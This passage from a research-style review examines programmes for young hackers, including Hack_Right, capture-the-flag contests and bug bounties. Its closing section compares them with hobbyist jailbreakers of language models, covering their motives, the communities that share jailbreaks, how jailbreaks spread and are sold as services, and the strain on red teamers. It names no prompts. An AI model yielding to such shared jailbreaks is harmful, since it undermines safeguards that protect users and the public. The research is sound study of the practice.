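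If hackers learn from each other, as social learning theory holds, a mentor can help by introducing a boy to people who admire the same skills but use them legally. NPO Radio 1's *Jonge hackers krijgen een tweede kans om hun talent goed te gebruiken* ("Young hackers get a second chance to use their talent well") describes participants' new network of specialists as the most valuable part of the Dutch programme Hack_Right. Barry van Kampen, an ethical hacker (someone who looks for security flaws with the owner's permission) who helped set up the programme, says participants are glad to meet someone they can talk to in programming language.

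A mentor may also change how a young hacker sees himself. In terms of labelling theory, a professional who treats him as a future colleague offers him an alternative to the label "criminal", which he may prefer.

Teaching technical skills is a more doubtful aim, since it could also make a participant a better criminal. That risk is probably small for most participants, because computer skills correlate only weakly with hacking even among school pupils. Participants tend not to know the rules, such as whose permission they need before testing a system. The prospect of a career in security should give them a reason to follow those rules, because they would have more to lose from a conviction.

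These are plausible mechanisms, but nobody has shown that they work on young hackers.

### How Hack_Right works

The Dutch police and Public Prosecution Service developed Hack_Right for young people who have committed a first cyber-dependent offence. Computer Weekly's *Young Dutch cyber criminals get re-education rather than jail time* describes the pilot's rules. Participants had to be between 12 and 23, confess, and be willing to cooperate. Those who refused went through the normal court process. Prosecutors could use Hack_Right instead of a conventional punishment or combine the two.

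The programme had four modules:

1. Participants face what they did, in some cases by meeting the victim.
2. They learn where the law draws the line online.
3. They learn about legal ways to use their skills, for example at a hackerspace, a shared workshop for people interested in technology.
4. A coach helps them look for a career.

Police and other public bodies usually ran the first two modules, and companies such as Deloitte helped with the others. At the host organisation, participants learn about ethical hacking, complete technical assignments and reflect on their offence. The coaching sometimes lasts half a year.

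A 16-year-old who used a teacher's password to change his grades might explain himself to the teacher, go over the law with a police officer, and then visit a security company to practise finding and reporting flaws in a test system.

The police also hoped that a milder response would encourage victims to come forward. Lisanne van Dijk, a policy adviser with the Dutch police, told Computer Weekly that small companies and schools sometimes don't press charges because they don't want to ruin a young person's life with a criminal record. If Hack_Right changes their minds, police will meet some young hackers earlier. But some young people whose schools would otherwise have dealt with them will also enter the justice system, which is a form of net-widening.

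### What the evaluation of Hack_Right found

The only evaluation of Hack_Right so far covers 14 completed pilots. It draws on programme documents and 28 interviews with people who developed the programme, referred offenders to it, ran it or took part in it. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* summarises the results, and *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* (Schiks, van ’t Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2024) reports them in a journal.

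The content of the pilots varied between participants. Some tailoring is sensible, because a booter customer and a boy who writes malware need different things. But if one participant gets months of coaching and another only a few assignments, it is hard to define Hack_Right, let alone tell whether it works. The evaluators recommend strengthening its programme integrity, meaning how closely the people running a programme follow its design.

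Programme design also needs work. *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?* describes the scientific basis for linking particular risk factors to cybercriminals as "still fragile". Even a well-run programme could achieve nothing if it builds on the wrong risk factor.

The people who ran the pilots were generally satisfied, while the participants were more critical. Either view could be biased, since professionals who give their time to a programme have reason to think well of it, and a teenager who is there because of an offence may resent even a good one. Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, and the evaluators did not measure reoffending.

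Such a small group could hardly have shown whether Hack_Right worked anyway. Suppose each pilot had one participant, and 15 per cent of them would normally reoffend, roughly the rate among under-18s in the British programme. If Hack_Right had no effect, about two of the 14 would reoffend on average, and there would be a one in ten chance that none did.

### What former hackers' stories can tell us

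British placements have produced some encouraging stories. The BBC's *The teenage hackers who've been given a second chance* describes Bluescreen, a security company in Plymouth that employs hackers the authorities think deserve a second chance. One of them, Jack, had stolen personal information from thousands of people and was 19 when police came to his home. The Independent's *Child hackers who break law helped into high-flying IT jobs* reports that a Gloucestershire security company hired one person through Cyber Choices in the programme's early days.

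So a young offender can end up in a legal job in security, and some employers will take the risk of hiring one. But reporters who visit such a company meet the people it hired and kept, not those it rejected or those who dropped out. Jack might also have found legal work without the scheme.

Only some of the people police contact can realistically expect a job offer. A 14-year-old who has bought attacks from a booter is too young for most jobs and may have no talent for security. A mentor's attention may matter more for him than the prospect of a career.

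### A one-day event for teenagers who have not been caught

Hack_Right starts after an offence has come to light. The Dutch police also run re_B00TCMP ("Reboot Camp"), which the security company Kaspersky mentions alongside Hack_Right. In *Jong ICT-talent op het rechte pad houden* ("Keeping young ICT talent on the right path"), Andriessen, van Leuken and van ’t Hoff-de Goede (2024) evaluated a one-day police event that fits the description of re_B00TCMP. They left out the event's name so that teenagers who look it up won't easily find the report.

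The event is for people aged 12 to 25 who are interested in computers and inclined to test legal limits online. The police team that developed it drew on Hack_Right and the British workshops. During the day, a police officer explains the law, an ethical hacker gives a talk, and security and gaming companies describe their work. Participants also try a hacking challenge and play video games with police officers. A separate programme for parents and teachers is meant to help them supervise what young people do online.

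The invitations emphasise talent and do not mention crime. This avoids labelling anyone as an offender, which is sensible when most of those invited have no proven offence. But a participant who later discovers the purpose of the day may feel that the police deceived him.

For the evaluation, the researchers first examined the plans in 2022, which The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Keeping Young ICT Talent on the Right Path* calls a solid first step that needed better documentation and wider reach. They then observed three editions of the event in 2022 and 2023, held interviews, and collected questionnaires from 63 young people, 17 parents or teachers and 49 of the people running it.

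Recruitment was the main difficulty. Staff gave guest lessons at schools and advertised on social media, then asked young people to take an online test of their technical skills.

| Stage, all three editions | Number |
|---|---|
| Completed tests | 736 |
| Young people invited | 403 |
| Young people who attended | 97 |

Only about a quarter of those invited came. Andriessen and colleagues suggest that distance, timing and police involvement may have put people off. Teenagers who are already breaking the law have the most reason to avoid a police-run event, so the researchers recommend that another organisation run it and the police contribute only parts of the day.

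The selection was also looser than planned. Organisers invited a considerable number of young people whose risk scores were too low to qualify, because their technical skills were high. Some of the 97 would therefore probably have stayed out of trouble anyway.

Most participants enjoyed the day. In two editions they liked the talk on ethical hacking best. They found gaming with the police less instructive, which makes sense because in two editions the officers hardly mentioned legal limits while playing. A majority said the event had motivated them to develop their skills in a positive way, but they stated this intention during or soon after a pleasant day, and nobody has checked what they did next. The researchers want the police to improve the event before anyone tests its effect.

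### Mentoring for other young people in trouble

Evidence on mentoring in general is much stronger. *Supplementing Program Profiles in Evidence Clearinghouses with Insights for Practice* (2025) examines 47 American mentoring programmes with enough research behind them to be rated in CrimeSolutions. Randomised trials had tested 34 of these, but none has tested a mentoring programme for hackers.

*Mentoring Interventions to Affect Juvenile Delinquency and Associated Problems* (Tolan, Henry and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of mentoring for young people who had offended or were at risk of it, with outcomes including arrests, convictions and self-reported offending. In 2022 it was still the only review of how mentoring affects offending, according to *The effectiveness, implementation and cost effectiveness of mentoring programmes*, a plan for updating it. Past research on mentoring more broadly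 has found positive but moderate benefits that vary between young people, according to *Exploring Profiles of Risk and Protective Factors Among Youth Mentees* (Meldrum and Lyons, 2026).

Reviews usually express these benefits in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from each other. *Electronic mentoring to promote positive youth outcomes for young people under 25*, a plan for a review of online mentoring, cites two pooled estimates for face-to-face mentoring, 0.21 and 0.18, across a mix of outcomes including behaviour, emotional health and school results. At 0.21, a typical mentored teenager would do better than about 58 per cent of similar teenagers without a mentor, compared with 50 per cent if mentoring had no effect. For mentoring in schools, another review found no effect larger than 0.09, which is too small to matter much in practice.

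If mentoring had the same effect on reoffending, a rate of 15 per cent would fall to about 11 per cent. That would be worthwhile, but a trial would need roughly a thousand young people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

Later research on offending itself is less precise. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* reports that Edwards and colleagues found eight relevant studies and concluded that mentoring may reduce violence, but that they could not estimate by how much.

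The length of a mentoring relationship seems to matter a great deal. A trial of the American programme Big Brothers Big Sisters randomly assigned 1,138 adolescents to receive a mentor or no mentor. A later analysis found that high-risk adolescents whose match ended within three months lost self-worth and confidence in their schoolwork. The early ending may not have caused all of this, because teenagers whose lives are getting worse may also be more likely to lose their mentors. Still, the finding is a reason for caution, since matches often fail. Across 80 mentoring projects that the Youth Justice Board funded or oversaw in the early 2000s, more than half of the participants reportedly dropped out.

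The quality of the relationship matters too. *Does Natural Mentoring Matter?* (Van Dam, Smit and colleagues, 2018) pooled 30 studies of natural mentors, adults such as relatives or teachers whom a young person already knows. Having a natural mentor correlated only weakly with doing well (r = 0.106), and having a good relationship with one correlated more strongly. Both correlations may partly reflect that likeable, well-supported teenagers find mentors more easily.

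Reviewers disagree about whether structured programmes work better than unstructured ones. One review of 70 studies found that they do not, while another found that their effect was more than twice as large. So it is unclear whether Hack_Right would gain much from a fixed curriculum, though one would make it easier to evaluate.

### Is it fair to reward offenders?

Introducing a young hacker to Deloitte could reasonably seem unfair to teenagers who have never broken into anything. It might also encourage others to offend in order to get into the program. No study has tested whether this happens, but it seems unlikely to appeal to many teenagers, since they would have to get caught, confess, and trust a prosecutor to choose Hack_Right over a trial.

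The fairness complaint is harder to dismiss. The best answer is to offer similar opportunities to young people who have done nothing wrong, as the one-day event does. Some young people also find a legal route on their own. *Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking?* is based on interviews with 15 hackers who started ethical hacking before 18.

### Do companies get the easy cases?

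Hack_Right admits only first offenders who confess and cooperate. The police told Computer Weekly that they are selective because they want to turn around as many participants as possible. When places are scarce, it makes sense to give them to people who will use them, but these people are also the most likely to stop without help, and those left out may do more damage. Jubair, for example, had already been sentenced for hacking before the attack on Transport for London, so he would not have counted as a first offender.

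Selection also makes the results look better than they are. If more young people qualify than companies can take, organisers could draw lots for the places. Those who missed out would form a fair comparison group at almost no extra cost.

### Can young offenders make each other worse?

Social learning theory suggests that bringing young hackers together is risky, and Andriessen and colleagues saw some signs of this at the one-day event. Some participants bragged about their criminal skills. Some adults also made mistakes, such as referring to the young people as cyber offenders and demonstrating a hacking device without stressing that it should be used ethically. Many of the adults in charge felt they had too little training in working with at-risk young people, and at one edition of the event the organisers assigned group leaders at the last minute.

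None of this shows that anyone committed an offence as a result, and the researchers also saw participants help each other. An isolated teenager might benefit most from meeting others with the same interest. The organisers limited groups to 15, and the researchers advise using teachers as group leaders. After the event, participants could stay in touch on Discord, a chat platform. This may preserve good contacts, but it also allows bad ones to continue. A placement designed around one person, as in Hack_Right, seems safer in this respect.

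### Are there enough mentors?

When Hack_Right began, Dutch prosecutors saw about 70 young people a year for cybercrime, but only 14 pilots had finished by 2021. Far more teenagers offend without reaching a prosecutor. Companies pay their own costs at the one-day event, and their staff rarely have experience working with difficult teenagers.

Programmes may find more mentors by letting young people choose someone they already know, such as an uncle who works in IT or a computing teacher. *Effectiveness, working mechanisms, and implementation of youth-initiated mentoring for juvenile delinquents* describes this as promising, but none of the nine studies it cites from an earlier review had an experimental or quasi-experimental design. Such a mentor may know less about security but is more likely to still be around in a year. Given what happened to high-risk adolescents whose matches ended early,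 a programme that can't promise a mentor for more than a few weeks might do better not to offer one.

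## Do competitions, courses and bug bounties reach the teenagers most at risk?

Mentors are scarce, but an online contest can take tens of thousands of teenagers at once. Contests, courses and bug bounties offer young hackers a legal way to do something close to what they already enjoy. They can prevent crime only if some participants would otherwise have broken the law.

### How a capture-the-flag contest works

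In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers build computer systems with deliberate flaws and hide a short piece of text, the flag, in each one. Players who break in copy the flag into a scoring website to earn points. One puzzle might be a fake online shop that should show customers only their own orders, with the flag hidden in another customer's order. Other puzzles involve breaking a code or working out what an unfamiliar program does. In some contests, each team also has to defend its own system while attacking its rivals' systems. This is legal because the organisers own the systems and invite players to attack them.

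Contests offer fun, a challenge and better skills, which were the most common motives in the Cambridge survey. A scoreboard also lets players prove themselves to others. But a contest does little for someone who wants revenge, or for a boy who wants to use a booter to knock an opponent offline tonight. Some young hackers may also enjoy breaking in because it is forbidden, and they would lose that enjoyment if they were invited to do it.

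### What two British programmes achieved

From late 2017 to 2021, the British government funded Cyber Discovery, an online series of security puzzles and lessons for 14- to 18-year-olds, and later 13-year-olds. It aimed mainly to find talented teenagers and help them into security careers. The final year ended with an online event that included a capture-the-flag contest.

The UK government's *Cyber Discovery Evaluation* (2021) shows how quickly the numbers shrank from one stage to the next. These figures are for the third year:

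| Stage | Participants |
|---|---|
| Registered for the opening puzzles | 33,427 |
| Registered for the main game | 10,564 |
| Registered for the advanced lessons | 3,497 |
| Qualified as "elite" | 624 |
| Attended the elite camp | 240 |

Near the start of that year, 595 participants answered a survey, and 115 of them answered again about a year later. Those 115 rated their cyber security skills at 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10 in the first survey and 7.0 in the second, a statistically significant rise. The share who were very interested in studying cyber security fell from 61 to 48 per cent, and the share who were at least fairly interested in a career in it rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but both changes could be due to chance.

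Participants thought the programme had influenced them more than that. In a survey the following year, 73 per cent said it had made them more likely to study cyber security at university. But those who answered were probably keener than average, and people who enjoy a programme tend to give it credit. The before-and-after comparison is better evidence, but its sample was also skewed. Only 43 per cent of the 595 people in the first survey were very interested in studying cyber security, so the 115 who answered twice were unusually keen from the start, which also left less room for their interest to grow.

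The evaluators had no comparison group, and the company that ran the programme, SANS Institute, commissioned them. They did not report on offending.

After Cyber Discovery ended, the government launched Cyber Explorers, an online course for pupils aged 11 to 14. Ecorys UK and Perspective Economics' *Cyber Explorers Pilot Evaluation* (2022) covers its first five months. Schools registered 22,778 pupils, of whom 8,668 logged in and completed at least one module. Only 434 completed six of the seven available modules, partly because the last ones came out in June, near the end of the school year. Some classes may also have shared a screen, so the login figures may miss pupils who took part.

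This evaluation did compare participants with similar pupils who had not taken the course, but only 23 participants answered the questions before and after the course in the right order and also completed a module. They rated their understanding of cyber security 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than the comparison group did. Ecorys UK and Perspective Economics detected no effect on interest in studying or working in cyber security. None of the three questions they tracked over time was about offending; they covered understanding, skills and plans for further qualifications.

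Neither evaluation supports the claim that such programmes keep teenagers out of trouble. But the two programmes didn't set out to prevent crime, so it would be unfair to say they failed at it.

### Who enters, and who would have offended?

We can't tell from teenagers' good behaviour after a contest whether they stopped hacking illegally or would never have started. This selection problem affects any programme that people choose to join.

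Cyber Discovery's participants differed from the people police usually meet. In the last two years, girls made up about a third of participants, compared with under 1 per cent of referrals to Cyber Choices. Two-thirds of the participating schools were in the less deprived half of neighbourhoods. Teachers often chose pupils they thought would do well, and they are unlikely to think first of a pupil who has broken into the school's network.

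However, 81 per cent of the participants surveyed had studied computer science, and computing classes may contain many young offenders. Weulen Kranenbarg, Van der Toolen and Weerman (2022), in *Understanding cybercriminal behaviour among young people*, surveyed Dutch students on IT courses because they expected this group to be at higher risk. The survey had three rounds, and 892 students took part in the first and 808 in the second. In those two rounds, 51 and 45 per cent said they had recently committed at least one cyber-dependent offence. The most common was guessing a password, which about a quarter said they had done, but 11 to 16 per cent had hacked by more technical means, such as exploiting a flaw in software.

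So computing classes may be a good place to recruit for a contest, even if the pupils it attracts there aren't the ones most at risk. British computer science pupils may also be better behaved than these Dutch students, many of whom were on vocational courses.

In the Dutch survey, students who did more good with their skills also reported more kinds of offence, which casts doubt on the idea that teenagers choose between a legal path and an illegal one. VU Amsterdam's *ICT students exhibit both positive and negative online behaviour* (2022) scores good behaviour, such as helping people with computer problems and reporting security flaws, from 0 to 9. Each extra point went with about 30 per cent more kinds of cyber-dependent offence, after adjustment for age, self-control and other factors. A student with three more points would therefore report about 2.2 times as many kinds of offence (1.304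 cubed).

Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues suggest that these students like to challenge themselves online, sometimes legally and sometimes not. This is encouraging for contest organisers because it means some young offenders already enjoy legal alternatives. But having a legal outlet did not stop them all from offending.

Legal activities could still reduce crime despite the correlation. A very active student might commit four kinds of offence instead of six because he spends his evenings on legal puzzles. He would still report more offences than a classmate with no interest in hacking, so the survey would link legal activity with more crime.

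Researchers could separate these possibilities by using the entry rules that many programmes already have. From its second year, Cyber Discovery let people into the main game only if they solved at least eight of the 14 opening puzzles. People who solved seven were probably much like those who solved eight in skill and interest, but they didn't get in. If the two groups later offended at different rates, the game would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to measure offending through anonymous surveys, because proven hacking offences are too rare, as the Cyber Choices evaluation showed.

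Organisers can also reduce the selection problem by teaching a course to everyone. Teachers mostly used Cyber Explorers in ordinary computing lessons, so pupils did not have to volunteer. But a compulsory lesson is easier to ignore. Some pupils said they could skip through the material without consequences, and some teachers found it too easy for pupils over 12. A 14-year-old who can already break into the school's network would probably learn little from it.

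### Does teaching attacks create offenders?

Contests and courses teach people to attack systems, so they might make some participants more dangerous. The most direct evidence comes from Trabelsi (2011), *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks*, which describes university classes where students practised blocking and intercepting other computers' traffic in an isolated laboratory. Each time, malicious traffic from students' laptops on the university's real network increased considerably.

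Given the timing, the classes probably caused the increase, presumably because students tried out what they had just learned. This is a drawback of such teaching, but it does not show that the classes turned anyone into a criminal. We can't tell from traffic counts whether the students were attacking strangers or friends who had agreed to it, or whether they were still doing it a year later.

*Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, a later book chapter by Trabelsi, McCoey and Wang, used network logs and student surveys and again found a potentially high risk of misuse. It still recommends teaching attacks, together with ethics, because future security staff need to understand what they are defending against.

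Ethics lessons are sensible but may not be enough. In the Dutch survey of IT students, school rules about online behaviour had practically no relationship with cyber-dependent offending. Giving students a practice system they can legally attack from home might help more, because some will attack the campus network if it is the only target available after the classroom laboratory closes. Nobody appears to have tested this with Trabelsi's students.

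General technical knowledge seems to be only modestly linked to offending. Among the Dutch students, each extra point on a knowledge scale from 0 to 4 went with about 18 per cent more kinds of cyber-dependent offence, and some of that difference may arise because students who hack learn more about computers. Teenagers can also learn a great deal from videos and forums, where nobody explains the law.

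A career in computing may also be less protective than it sounds. *Cyber-offending and traditional offending over the life-course* used records on people suspected of crime in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2012, and compared different years in the same person's life. People were less likely to commit cybercrime in years when they lived with a partner. Having a job or being in education reduced traditional crime, but neither had a statistically significant relationship with cybercrime. In an article for CEP, Weulen Kranenbarg adds that working in IT and being in education were, if anything, associated with more cybercrime, perhaps because they provide more opportunities for it.

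Everyone in those records had been a suspect, so we can learn little from them about the many IT workers who never offend. But they are a reason to doubt that a course or job offer alone will keep a young offender out of trouble. The objection to teaching attacks is therefore partly right. Such teaching can lead to misuse, at least for a while, and organisers should plan for that. The evidence that it creates long-term offenders is much weaker.

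### Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties

Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws in real systems, rather than the ones built to be attacked in contests. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the system's owner, and neither of them publishes the details until the owner has fixed it. A bug bounty adds a reward and usually lists which systems people may test and how. Most bounties are for ordinary software, though some AI companies run them for their models too.

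Some events combine the excitement of a contest with real targets. Since 2017 The Hague has invited hackers to look for flaws in its systems. According to the website Stories of Purpose, the event grew from 37 hackers to more than 200, who reported 125 flaws in 2021. The city's whole cyber security team attends and responds to the reports as they come in.

Disclosure schemes exist to fix flaws, and they reach potential offenders at most as a side effect. Weulen Kranenbarg, Holt and van der Ham point out in *Don’t shoot the messenger!* that coordinated disclosure generally does not focus on people who would exploit a flaw instead of reporting it.

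The young people it does attract seem to have been inclined to report flaws from the start. For *Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking?*, Noordegraaf and Weulen Kranenbarg asked 15 hackers what had drawn them to ethical hacking before they were 18. Their reasons included an early interest in computers, a wish to make systems safer, and a belief that reporting flaws is a moral duty. Friends, parents, hacker communities and positive reactions from system owners mattered mainly later, by encouraging them to continue.

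Criminal hackers describe the same early interest in computers, so that interest cannot explain why these 15 took a different path. Their sense of duty might, but the study had no comparison group of criminal hackers, and people who have spent years as ethical hackers may remember their first motives as nobler than they were. The finding about owners' reactions is probably the most useful, because companies can change how they reply to a teenager far more easily than they can influence his morals.

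### How the Netherlands came to rely on its hackers

Dutch hackers experienced punishment first and cooperation later. *From Criminal to Crucial Participation* (Gardenier, 2025) traces this history through newspapers, court rulings and parliamentary papers.

In the 1980s, hacking was not yet a crime in the Netherlands. Young people broke into university networks for fun, out of curiosity, or because internet access was too expensive. Some told the owners about the flaws they found. Most companies ignored them, so the hackers often went to the press, which embarrassed the companies and alerted other intruders. In 1985, hackers got into patient records at the national public health institute, and the justice minister promised to make hacking illegal.

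The law took effect in 1993, with a maximum sentence of four years. The first hacker convicted under it had caused no direct damage, but he spent 38 days in custody before receiving a suspended sentence and a fine. Some hackers then gave up, while others continued in secret and used journalists to pass on their findings anonymously. A few founded an internet provider, XS4ALL, so they could get online without breaking into networks. One founder later called it a way to avoid prison. The law may have pushed them into this, but it worked so well because they could get what they wanted legally.

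Attitudes softened over the next two decades. In 2008, the chip maker NXP sued to stop researchers from publishing a flaw in a chip used in transport cards and building passes. The judge ruled that the danger came from the unsafe chip, not the publication. In 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, and security became a political issue. Dutch telecoms companies published disclosure rules in 2012, and the government issued a national guideline the following year.

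Hackers disliked the guideline at first because it protected them only if a company had adopted its own rules. A revised policy in 2018 also covered reports to organisations without such rules. The next year, volunteers founded the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which searches the internet for flaws and warns the owners. After a serious flaw in Citrix software, the Dutch Safety Board called volunteer researchers crucial to the response. By 2022, DIVD was receiving a government subsidy.

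Gardenier shows convincingly that a country can come to depend on people it used to prosecute. The history is much weaker evidence that disclosure rules reduce crime, because it contains no count of how many hackers stopped after 1993 or how many came forward later, and many of those who now report flaws might never have done any harm.

### What rules, credit and payment each contribute

Rules tell a young hacker where to stop, which can be hard to judge. In a Dutch case from 2013, a patient noticed a doctor's weak password, which gave access to medical records. He reported it, thought the reply was too slow, and went to a local television station with anonymised patient data he had downloaded as proof. The court accepted that he had acted in the public interest but fined him €750 because he could have waited longer and did not need the data. Prosecutors have since used the same tests, asking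 whether a hacker served the public interest, did no more than necessary, and had no less drastic way to achieve the same goal.

A 15-year-old could easily make the same mistake. DIVD's training arm therefore teaches people aged 8 to 18 what they may do and how to report a flaw so that the owner takes them seriously. In one example, a boy wants to help his girlfriend by deleting her photo from someone else's phone, which is well meant but illegal. SIDN's own fund helped pay for these lessons. SIDN's *We're making young hackers more aware of cybersecurity and online ethics* describes them but gives no results on offending.

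Rules also help only if hackers have somebody to report flaws to. In Intigriti's *Ethical Hacker Insights Report 2022* (2022), 70 per cent of the hackers said they had found a flaw with no clear way to report it. Intigriti runs bounty programmes for companies, so it has an interest in this finding, but the problem resembles the one Dutch hackers faced in the 1980s. A teenager who gets no answer may lose interest, or post the flaw online for attention.

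Credit satisfies the wish for recognition, which is one reason young hackers keep offending, and it can cost very little. People who reported flaws to the Dutch government received a T-shirt that read "I hacked the Dutch government and all I got was this lousy t-shirt". A boy can wear that to school and boast about something legal. Together with the interviews about owners' reactions, this suggests that a prompt, friendly reply may be the best-value reward a company can offer a beginner.

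Payment probably matters more to older and more skilled hackers. In 2009, American hackers started a campaign called No More Free Bugs, which objected to giving companies their work for nothing, and more companies began to offer bounties. A bounty can also compete with what a criminal might pay for a flaw. But money was a rare motive in the Cambridge survey, and bounties are an unreliable income for a beginner. A programme usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, so someone can work for weeks and earn nothing, which makes bounties a poor replacement for the money a teenager already makes from crime.

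All three depend on someone having time to read the reports. HackerOne, another company that runs bounty programmes, says that submissions have risen by 76 per cent and that the number of critical flaws awaiting a fix has grown 25-fold. AI tools may have contributed, since they can find real flaws and also write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. These figures do not separate the two, and staff have to check both. If they accept reports only from hackers with a proven record, they will save time but shut out beginners, including the teenagers whom a friendly reply might have influenced most.

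## How closely do hobbyist jailbreakers resemble young hackers?

Hobbyist jailbreakers seem to resemble young hackers in their motives and in how they learn from each other. They differ most in detection and reuse. A developer can see attempts to jailbreak a model it runs on its own servers, whereas police rarely see hacking as it happens. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, strangers with worse aims can use it without any skill.

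No study appears to have followed young jailbreakers over time, so nobody knows how many of them stop, how many go on to commit crimes, or whether a warning changes what they do. The most useful research on why people jailbreak is mainly about adults.

### What jailbreakers say about their motives

In December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The video calls lasted nearly an hour on average. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, grouped the labels, and built a theory from them rather than testing a hypothesis set in advance.

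Most participants attacked models in their own time, citing curiosity and fun. One described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could absorb him for an hour or two. Some worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. Others liked the attention, including one whose post reached about 100,000 people, and some hoped that someone would hire them to do it. These motives resemble those in the Cambridge survey of people British police had contacted.

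However, the participants were quite unlike the teenagers in police programmes. Half had a postgraduate degree, and their employers included Microsoft and Google, although they also included a student, an artist and someone who managed stock at a cannabis farm. None admitted wanting to do harm, but Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to tell them about anything illegal. They also recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and then made the absence of malice part of their definition of the activity. So the interviews are good evidence that harmless motives exist, but they can't show how common malicious ones are.

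In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and analysed survey answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter of these users (231 people) had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information were about equally common reasons, with 120 to 129 people naming each.

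The survey question about getting past refusals was very broad, much like the Millennium Cohort Study's question about hacking. One respondent wanted help with a gory scene for a book, and another believed the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Even so, if about 36 per cent of adults used a chatbot weekly and a quarter of them had tried to get past a refusal, then about 9 per cent of all UK adults had done so by mid-2024. Behaviour that common is not much use as a warning sign of future crime.

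The survey also suggests that jailbreaking appeals to a wider range of people than hacking does. Women made up 26 per cent of those who had tried jailbreaking, whereas hardly any of the people referred to the British police programme were girls. Referrals depend partly on whom schools and police notice, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

Age made no statistically significant difference to jailbreaking among the adults Grosse and Ebert surveyed, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that jailbreakers grow out of it. If jailbreaking peaked at around 20, like the offending of the hackers in Dutch police records, we might expect it to be much more common among younger adults. But the survey's youngest group spanned ages 18 to 34, which could easily hide such a peak, and a survey that questions people once can't show who has stopped.

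### What jailbreaking communities share

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed belonged to a loose community spread over Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. They tried out each other's ideas, changed them and posted the results. One compared this to improvised theatre and estimated that the active core was no more than a dozen people on Twitter. Some collected other people's examples and added notes. They were careful to give credit and refused credit for ideas that weren't theirs.

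Social learning theory fits these communities well, since newcomers can learn methods and attitudes and receive praise in the same place. The praise seems to go mainly to those who publish. Only one participant recalled any negative feedback, from someone who thought publicising jailbreaks would make them more popular. A teenager who joined such a community would therefore have had much more encouragement to post what he found than to keep it private.

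*Do Anything Now* (2023) traced how jailbreaks spread. They usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. But one family of related jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because members had asked each other not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. So some groups were more secretive, and their members are unlikely to volunteer for interviews.

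By late 2023, some websites were offering models packaged with jailbreaks as a service. Like booters, these sites require no skill from their customers. The timings date from when chatbots were new, and jailbreaks may spread faster now.

Defenders also learn from what these communities publish. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or use sets of test prompts for AI models, and found that observing jailbreaks from the outside world was one motive for this work. A private report would usually help a developer as much as a public post, with less risk.

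### The mental strain of jailbreaking

Jailbreaking can be distressing in a way that most hacking is not, because a successful attempt may produce violent or abusive text. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this endangers red teamers' mental health. They cite earlier research and press accounts of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (distress at having acted against one's own moral beliefs).

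Knowing that the other party is a machine may not do much to prevent stress. In one experiment that Pendse and colleagues describe, people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner who they knew was not real. They showed physical signs of stress even when the learner appeared only as text, though less strongly than when they could see and hear her.

Most of this evidence concerns workers who have to repeat the task every day, whereas a hobbyist can choose a sillier topic or stop. Red teamers' experiences also vary, and participants in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. At the end of 2024 there was little research on the psychological effects, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024).

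*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 20 students and graduates of less prestigious South Korean universities tried to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. The researchers took measurements before and after the task. The participants experienced stress and thought more negatively about their own group, but they also felt empowered by helping to protect others. The researchers had turned away seven applicants with possible symptoms of trauma, so a less carefully chosen group might have reacted worse. The experiment had no comparison group, and its participants faced insults about their own background, which most hobbyists would not.

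Nobody has measured these effects in teenagers. It would still be sensible for any programme that teaches red teaming to keep teenagers away from the most disturbing topics and let them stop at any time.

### A point-by-point comparison

| | Young hackers | Hobbyist jailbreakers | How similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Mostly fun, challenge and status | Fun, curiosity and status, sometimes information | Very |
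| Peers | Friends and forums teach and praise | Online communities do the same | Very, for those who join one |
| Skill needed | None for a booter, a lot for some break-ins | Often only ordinary writing | Partly |
| Victim | Usually a definite person or organisation | Often nobody | Not very |
| Legality | Usually a clear offence | Much less clear | Not very |
| Chance of detection | Low | Potentially high on a developer's own servers | Not very |
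| Reuse by others | Others need a tool, a service or some skill | Others can copy the text | Partly |

Jailbreaking takes little skill because people do it in everyday language. Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people in which participants without special training could jailbreak models effectively, though those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. One of their interviewees had challenged friends and family to try it as a game. An offer of technical training or a security career may therefore appeal to fewer jailbreakers than hackers, since some jailbreakers may be more interested in writing than in computers.

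The lack of an obvious victim matters because some interventions, such as Hack_Right's meetings with victims and the Dutch advert about spoiling games for others, depend on one. A boy who has got a chatbot to swear in a private conversation has nobody to apologise to. One interviewee said of such cases, "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" Hackers often use "nobody was hurt" as an excuse, in Matza's terms, but it may be true when a jailbreaker says it.

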